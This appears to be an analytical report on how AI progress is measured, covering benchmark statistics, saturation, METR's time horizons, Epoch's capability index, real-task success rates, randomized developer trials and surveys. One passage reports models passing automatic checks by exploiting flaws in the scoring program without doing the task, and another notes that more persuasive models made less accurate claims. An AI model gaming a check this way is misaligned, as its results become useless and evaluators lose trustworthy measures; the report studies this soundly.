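Here p is the observed rate (0.6), n is the number of tasks (5) and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The centre is 0.557 and the margin 0.326, so the interval runs from about 23 to 88 percent. The simpler textbook formula gives 17 to 103 percent, but a rate can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who ignored this uncertainty might announce progress if the next model solved four of five tasks, even though that model's interval, 38 to 96 percent, overlaps much of the first. Narrowing the margin to about 10 points takes about 90 tasks. If each took 160 hours, one human attempt at all of them would cost at least $720,000.

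Running the same five tasks again is cheaper than adding new ones but reduces the error less. In a large pool of tasks, a model might succeed 90 percent of the time on half and 30 percent of the time on the rest. If a tester draws n tasks and runs each k times, the standard error of the score is √((0.09 + 0.15/k)/n), where 0.09 comes from differences between tasks and 0.15 from differences between runs. Running five tasks once each gives a standard error of 22 points, and running each ten times reduces it to 14. Running fifty tasks once each also takes 50 attempts but gives a standard error of 7 points.

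METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Reporting only the central estimate would have suggested that progress had clearly accelerated, when the data were too imprecise to show whether it had.

Published scores can also mislead because companies usually announce them when they release a model, which may be long after they first obtained them. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton) describes a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, that companies should release their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

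### How long hard tests last

Even a sound test eventually stops telling the top models apart as they improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this saturation, in which the top models cluster at a high score, from stagnation, in which they cluster at a low one. When a test has stagnated, a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n questions, they estimate the standard error of the gap as √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n), and divide the gap by this to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top models become harder to tell apart. On a 400-question test where s₁ is 92 percent and s₅ is 88 percent, the standard error is 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation.

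Dividing by n instead of √n, as in ordinary sampling theory, would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an index of 0.03, which counts as low. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. When they tried n, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3 percent stayed in the same category out of five. Their finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on this choice and is less reliable than the ranking.

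The study of 60 benchmarks also found that older benchmarks were more often saturated and that private test sets gave no clear protection against this. Only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. Keeping a test secret can prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the test can still become saturated as models get better at the task.

Of the four tests below, all hard at first, only MMLU lasted for the two years a useful indicator needs:

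| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | About 3 years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) | A little over a year |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |

About 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors, as Lee notes, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects, still looked far from its limit in April 2026. By that autumn, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the original version among its retired tests and used a subset called HLE-Diamond instead.

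FrontierMath Tier 4 contains the benchmark's research-level problems. After the launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a record of 10 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88 percent on the corrected version. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The June correction accounts for some of the rise, but a programme that tested only each July would still have recorded one score near the bottom and the next near the top, without showing when the change happened.

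### Replacing a test without losing the trend

Besides monthly refreshes and restricted access, Sarma and colleagues recommend questions that a program generates at the moment of testing. Fresh questions reduce contamination, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. When METR updated its task set by adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55 percent, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes the faster trend mainly to a slightly different mix of task difficulty, so anyone tracking progress who simply switched to the new figures would have mistaken a change in the test for faster AI progress.

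Evaluators can separate the two effects by running the old and new tests on the same models. METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A programme should therefore run its next test on today's models while they are still available, even if most of them score close to zero.

Scores stay comparable for longer when test questions are private, because testers can reuse the same questions, but few outsiders can find the mistakes. Anyone could examine the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and at least one person outside OpenAI did, whereas FrontierMath's errors were mostly in problems that only a small group could see.

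A reserve of harder problems lets a test measure higher levels of ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 unsolved problems, for which a model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This removes most of the work of marking, but an error in the formal statement of a problem could let a model prove something easier than intended. Nobody has solved the problems, so there is no human baseline, and if models kept scoring zero, we would learn little about how close they were to succeeding.

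For software, a reserve means tasks that take people 40, 80 or 160 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, estimates that METR's existing and still incomplete human baselines took several researcher-years. It predicts that adding more will get exponentially harder as tasks get longer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could build suitable tasks fast enough to measure the models of late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) acknowledged that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

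## Putting different tests on one scale

A benchmark can't rank the best models if it is saturated or so hard that they all score no better than guessing. As Epoch AI explains, models now go from guessing to saturation so fast that a single benchmark can't show whether long-run progress is speeding up or slowing down. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, is typical. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 2 scored 35 percent in July 2023, only 10 points above guessing, and Grok 4 scored 87 percent in July 2025.

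To track progress after models near the top score on one test, a programme has to put that test and harder ones on a common scale. The raw scores don't form a trend, because 40 percent on a new test may take more ability than 90 percent on the old one. Scores for one skill also can't substitute for scores for another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the speech-recognition scores available in 2013 gave no indication that reading-comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016. To build a common scale, METR orders tasks by how long they take people, while Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on several.

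### Time horizons

METR's original suite joined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. Witkin counts 66 single steps that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is 0.5, a model succeeds half the time on tasks whose length equals its horizon. The logarithms are to base 2, so each doubling of task length counts as one step.

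Two published horizons determine the whole curve. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so β times the number of doublings between the two horizons equals ln 4, or 1.39. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, which is 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50 percent horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(−0.41 × 1.73), or about 33 percent.

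With this β, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A model with a 50 percent horizon of nearly five hours would complete 80 percent of tasks that take people 27 minutes and a third of those that take 16 hours. Two models with the same 50 percent horizon can still be very different to work with. If β were 1, a model with this horizon would have an 80 percent horizon of 110 minutes and would complete only 15 percent of 16-hour tasks.

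Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was a record, but The Decoder notes that its 80 percent horizon was about the same as older models'. The 50 percent figure is more relevant to a programmer who can easily check each result and throw away the failures. A company that sends the output straight to customers needs a much higher success rate, and the horizon at that rate may be only minutes long.

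### Corrections and cheating

METR has revised its time horizon estimates several times. When it moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, the new estimates generally fell within the confidence intervals of the old ones (METR, 2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because those intervals are wide. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of data.

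In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to the 12 hours that Lee cites. If horizons double every four months, a 20 percent cut equals a little over one month of progress, so the correction hardly affects the long-run trend.

Cheating affects the estimate far more. In some runs a model passes the automatic check without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, an increase that would normally take around 18 months.

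Someone deciding whether to hand work to the model should count cheating as failure, because a faked result is useless to them. Someone assessing dangerous capabilities may prefer to exclude those runs, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. A tracker that published only one of the three figures, without its scoring rule, could report either a stall or a very large jump, depending on which figure it chose.

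The two higher values also lie well outside the range the suite could measure. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks driving the original calculation took people eight hours or less. An estimate of 71 or 270 hours depends almost entirely on assuming that the fitted curve keeps its shape where there are hardly any tasks to check it.

### METR's November 2026 update

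On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for publicly available models on a new suite, TH2. TH2 adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original suite's, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

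The exponential trend continued. According to figures from The Information, a technology news site, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table combines this with the earlier horizons that Lee lists, counting a working week as 40 hours.

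| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Months per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours (new suite) | 4.0 |

The rates in the last column are rough because each depends on only two noisy estimates, and the last rate also compares results from two different suites. They don't establish that the trend slowed after February 2026. Astra's result is consistent with both a doubling time of 3.6 months and the four months that METR's chart had shown before. Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 46 hours by September at the faster rate and about 40 at the slower one, and either could be described as a working week. Over a year, the faster rate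 multiplies the horizon by ten and the slower one by eight, and the gap widens the further a forecaster extends the line.

The new suite also addresses a doubt about the old one. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task many times and rewards success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choices with no quick, clear check, such as which research direction to pursue. If horizons were measured only on checkable tasks, they could keep doubling while models made little progress on the rest of a researcher's job.

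METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to a researcher's decisions about what is worth doing than a programming task with a hidden test is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

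A count of zero can overstate how far away a capability is. A model that produced a useful design 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 20 attempts. The scores also depend on the taste of one organisation's staff, who may look for the kind of evaluation they would have designed themselves. But the result limits what the working-week figure means. Even if agents could carry out a week of the work, a laboratory that wanted to automate AI research would still need people to decide what to test.

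### Estimating ability from overlapping benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times, because it treats ability and difficulty as hidden quantities that a statistical model can infer from ordinary benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded and took part in. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

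score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, meaning how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. On a multiple-choice test, the curve has to start from the guessing rate instead of zero.

Suppose three models come out a year apart and the only tests are an easy one and a hard one, both with a slope of 1. The oldest model has taken only the easy test, the newest only the hard test, and the middle one both. We set the easy test's difficulty to 0. The oldest model scores 50 percent on it, so its capability is also 0. The middle model scores 82 percent on the easy test, so its capability is 1.5, since σ(1.5) is 0.82. It scores 18 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 1.5 units above the model's capability, at 3. The newest model scores 50 percent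 on the hard test, so its capability is also 3. We can then use the formula to predict the two missing scores.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 5% (predicted) | 0 |
| Middle | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Newest | 95% (predicted) | 50% | 3 |

The two steps are equal on the joint scale. The easy test alone would show a gain of 32 points followed by one of 13, so progress would seem to be slowing. The hard test alone would show 13 points and then 32, so progress would seem to be accelerating.

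This result depends on the slope. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.25, the newest model's capability would also be 2.25, and the second step would be half as large as the first. The slope can't be determined from one model that has taken both tests, so the method needs many models with scores on more than one test. Ho and colleagues used existing scores from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and the resulting ranking matched their experience of using the models. On their original scale, the leading models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

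METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. METR sets each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans and gives every model its own slope, while Epoch infers difficulty from scores and gives every benchmark its own slope. A steady rise in the logarithm of the horizon looks like a straight line on Epoch's chart and an accelerating curve on METR's only because METR's results are often plotted in hours.

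Other organisations now build similar indexes. Kinniment and colleagues' update includes METR's capability index, the MCI. Anthropic has an internal index, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on it since October 2025.

### Whether the units mean anything

A one-unit gain on either scale may not represent the same improvement at every point. If horizons in hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours to Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings, the same step is 1.3, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The data don't determine whether hours or doublings describe the improvement correctly.

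ECI has no natural unit either. Epoch originally put GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 because it changed the scale. Rescaling is harmless, like switching from metres to feet, but the choice of S-shaped curve affects the relative size of the gaps between scores. Under Epoch's curve, a rise from 95 to 98 percent on a benchmark counts for about as much as a rise from 50 to 73 percent. Under the curve based on the normal distribution, which statisticians also use for test scores, the first rise counts for only two thirds as much as the second. Both curves may fit the data about equally well, particularly when wrong answer keys and contamination distort the scores near the top.

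The choice of benchmarks can also distort the index. Designers write tests that current models fail but later ones might pass, and they stop running tests that no longer separate the leading models. If they began to write tests that covered a narrower range of ability, small improvements would produce large jumps in score. A statistical model of the scores could correct for this only if its assumptions about slope and shape were right. Otherwise, the index might show faster progress because test design had changed.

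Agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not in WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration there. Even so, the three positive results may reflect companies' training priorities more than a general acceleration.

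These objections matter more for some uses of the scales than for others. The order of the models is fairly robust, since a model that does better across dozens of tests will usually rank higher under any reasonable curve. We can also ask when a model will complete half of these 40-hour tasks, whether or not the hours form a proper scale of ability. But whether progress has accelerated by 20 percent may depend on the scale, so before acting on an acceleration, a programme should check that it appears on more than one scale and on tasks that companies are not training for.

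### Measuring in dollars

In August 2026 METR proposed money as another common unit. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, while people are cheaper above it. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the idea grew out of METR's earlier tests, in which agents often solved cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew.

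METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500.

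The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000 on computing and running costs. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1 percent, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. With $3,300, the agent with the highest horizon and a person would each achieve a speedup of about 1.3 percent. With the full $10,000, a person would be expected to achieve about 4 percent.

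The estimate of human cost is uncertain. METR puts the total human effort on the contest at about $250,000, but a 33-fold speedup at a steady $2,500 per percent would have cost more than three times as much. The two figures are consistent only if early improvements were much cheaper than later ones. An error in the human cost would also change the AI's result. If people needed $5,000 per percent, the horizon of an agent whose gains levelled off at 1.3 percent would rise to about $6,500 with no change in the agent's performance.

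Even so, the measure records small gains that a pass-or-fail test would miss, and it includes the cost of experiments. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though he considered that most of them only adjusted settings. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the published values were already behind the frontier when they appeared. They also cover only agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for the parts it does well might do better than either working alone, but testing this would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

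### Unrepresentative tasks and people

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care METR took over its tasks but call the time axis arbitrary. METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes, but they argue that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half right on each. For creative work, human time may hardly indicate difficulty, since a good song can take anywhere from an afternoon to years to write.

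This is a sound objection to treating a horizon as a property of the model alone. The two imagined sets differ by a factor of 40, or more than five doublings, which is over 20 months of progress at the recent rate. A horizon therefore always depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. The objection is weaker against a trend measured on one fixed collection, because an arbitrary starting level does not determine how fast later models improve. It would apply to the trend if companies trained specifically for that kind of task, as Marcus and Davis suspect they do.

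Witkin's criticisms concern the tasks and the people METR timed. METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features of real work such as changing conditions and mistakes with serious consequences. No model in the original study had a success rate above 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. He also estimates that about a third of the task families in the middle set had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. The low success rate on messier tasks is strong evidence that the horizons of early 2025 were too high for messy work. Later models have improved a great deal, and this result can't show whether the gap has since widened or narrowed.

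He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. But METR also paid bonuses for success and for being the fastest. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour of work earned $75, while being the fastest earned $300, so someone with a good chance of being the fastest had more to lose than gain by working slowly. There were only about three successful attempts per task, so one unusually slow or quick person could still shift a task's time considerably.

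The trend would be distorted only if people's times were inflated more on long tasks than on short ones. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose from four minutes to 12 hours in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. If the longest times were double their correct values and the shortest were accurate, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months. That error would be large enough to throw off a forecast for a particular year, but growth would still be rapid.

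None of this shows how well a model will do in an actual job. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, though METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that figures from inside AI companies contradict extrapolations of the chart. For instance, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. That would put their 50 percent horizon for this work at a few hours at most, far short of a working week.

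## Measuring what AI does in real work and in society

Lee notes that in real workplaces, one task often depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Benchmarks leave out most of these difficulties, so a model can do much better on a test than in a job. Test scores also don't measure deployment or social effects.

A tracking programme therefore needs a second set of measurements. It can use records of real tasks, controlled trials, surveys and public statistics, each of which misses different things.

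### Success on real tasks

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed records of how well agents do at real work. For its September 2026 report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed to do them, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In November it reported that the success rate had risen between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

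The rates vary widely between types of work. The table shows the three figures that OpenAI highlighted and two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
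| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Uneven success limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. If they made half the work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

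The successes also include tasks where people helped the agent. In the September data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) repeats OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. As an invented example, suppose that in March 10 percent of the tasks were monitoring, with a success rate of 50 percent, and the rest were coding, with a rate of 20 percent. The overall rate is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 percent. By October, monitoring makes up 40 percent of the tasks and succeeds 79 percent of the time, while coding succeeds 24 percent of the time,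 so the overall rate is 0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 24 = 46 percent. With March's mix of tasks, October's agents would have scored only 29.5 percent, so most of the apparent gain came from giving them easier work.

The September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. If tasks also became harder within each time band, the overall rate would instead understate the improvement. A company could settle the question by publishing monthly success rates for each type of task, along with an average that holds the mix of task types fixed.

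### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80 percent horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Projections from benchmarks are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. They use the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch's capability index.

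We can check the size of the gap by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published rates, treating the two time bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80 percent horizon hardly changed, which agrees with Naam's claim that reliable performance on real tasks is improving far more slowly than the projections imply. But both 80 percent figures come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so they depend heavily on its shape. A change in the mix of delegated tasks could also have flattened the curve.

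Another reply to Naam is that the two sets of hours may measure different people's time. METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it lists at 16 minutes might take METR's programmers as long as 160 minutes. Naam acknowledges this but points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Even after the full correction, the projections would be 3.3 times too long for OpenAI and 4.1 times too long for Google, a lag of about seven or eight months at one doubling every four months. So the present gap alone doesn't refute the forecasts of rapid progress, and the growth rate on real tasks matters more. Naam has only one period of data for Google, so he can't calculate a growth rate there.

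Success on separate tasks also doesn't establish that research as a whole is faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's newest model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components are becoming automated. OpenAI researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae, some of those working on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

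Spending on agents is easier to measure than success, but it is weaker evidence of results. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62 percent in a month. The agents' running time came to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, but they would also rise if researchers launched many agents and threw away most of the output.

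### Controlled trials

Records of real tasks don't show what would have happened without AI. Researchers can estimate this with a controlled trial, in which they choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. The groups should then differ only by luck and by the effect of AI.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and METR later said they had overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. They knew the code well and used early 2025 tools, so the result may not apply to beginners, unfamiliar code or later agents.

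METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time a task took:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

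Neither interval from the second trial rules out a slowdown. The evidence for a change between the trials is stronger. If these are 95 percent intervals and the two results are independent, the difference of 37 points has a standard error of about 15, so the true difference is plausibly between about 7 and 67 points. That suggests AI had become more helpful to these developers, although the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't.

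METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, mainly because of which developers and tasks it left out. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

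Holding back even one such task can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32 percent. If the developer submits only the other nine, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

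Measuring time became harder too. Some developers worked on another task while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long the first task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

METR suggests several other designs. Researchers could give every developer the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back but make the work less realistic. They could also have each person work entirely with or entirely without AI. This reduces bias from which tasks developers choose to submit, but it increases bias from which developers agree to take part, and it takes more participants to detect the same effect. Short, intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. All of these designs would get more expensive as AI improves, because the paid time needed to do the same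 tasks without AI would grow relative to the time needed with it.

Trials can also measure uplift in dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, in two groups of about 76. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus in a laboratory. Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with language models completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group.

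This trial is weak evidence that language models gave no help. The difference of −1.4 points has a standard error of about 3.8, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −9 and +6 points. At the upper end, models would almost double the completion rate. The individual steps are more informative because more people completed them. In cell culture, 69 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The experiment used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much later models would help. Models of biological harm, covered in a later section, need an estimate like this as an input.

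Persuasion trials can be much larger because a conversation takes minutes and a questionnaire records the outcome. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

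Groups this large let researchers detect small effects. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 10,000 is about 0.35 points, compared with about four points for two groups of 76. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, and outside an experiment many people would ignore the model or stop reading. The trials therefore measure how persuasive a model is when people pay attention to it, and a forecast of its effect on an election would also need data on how often they do.

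### Surveys

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that would be hard to study in a trial. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

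AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their output, because they take on new tasks when AI makes them quick to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish 40 hours of ordinary work in 30 hours. She spends the remaining ten building interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand but add only a tenth to the value of her week. She has done 120 hours of work in 40, so her speed has tripled, but her output is worth only 1.1 times as much. The increase in value is more useful for estimating how AI affects research progress, but it is harder to judge because she has to imagine a week without AI and put a value on it.

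There are several reasons to distrust the answers. METR recruited mainly through the software site GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. People keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents gave a multiplier of ten or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may be better calibrated, or may give that trial too much weight.

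Relying on respondents' memory is another problem. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's first trial was running at that time and found a slowdown. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different people and quantities, but the trial's developers had also believed in a gain of about that size. They thought AI had cut their time by around 20 percent, which would make them 1.25 times as fast as without it, when they were actually 1/1.19, or 0.84, times as fast. Their estimate was therefore about 1.5 times too high. If the same error applied to the survey's upper estimate for 2026, a reported 2 would mean a true gain of about 1.3. Nobody has checked whether the error is still that large, so this correction is only a rough guide.

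Less careful surveys give much higher figures. Infobae reports that in informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which was studying the company at the time, considered the polls very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

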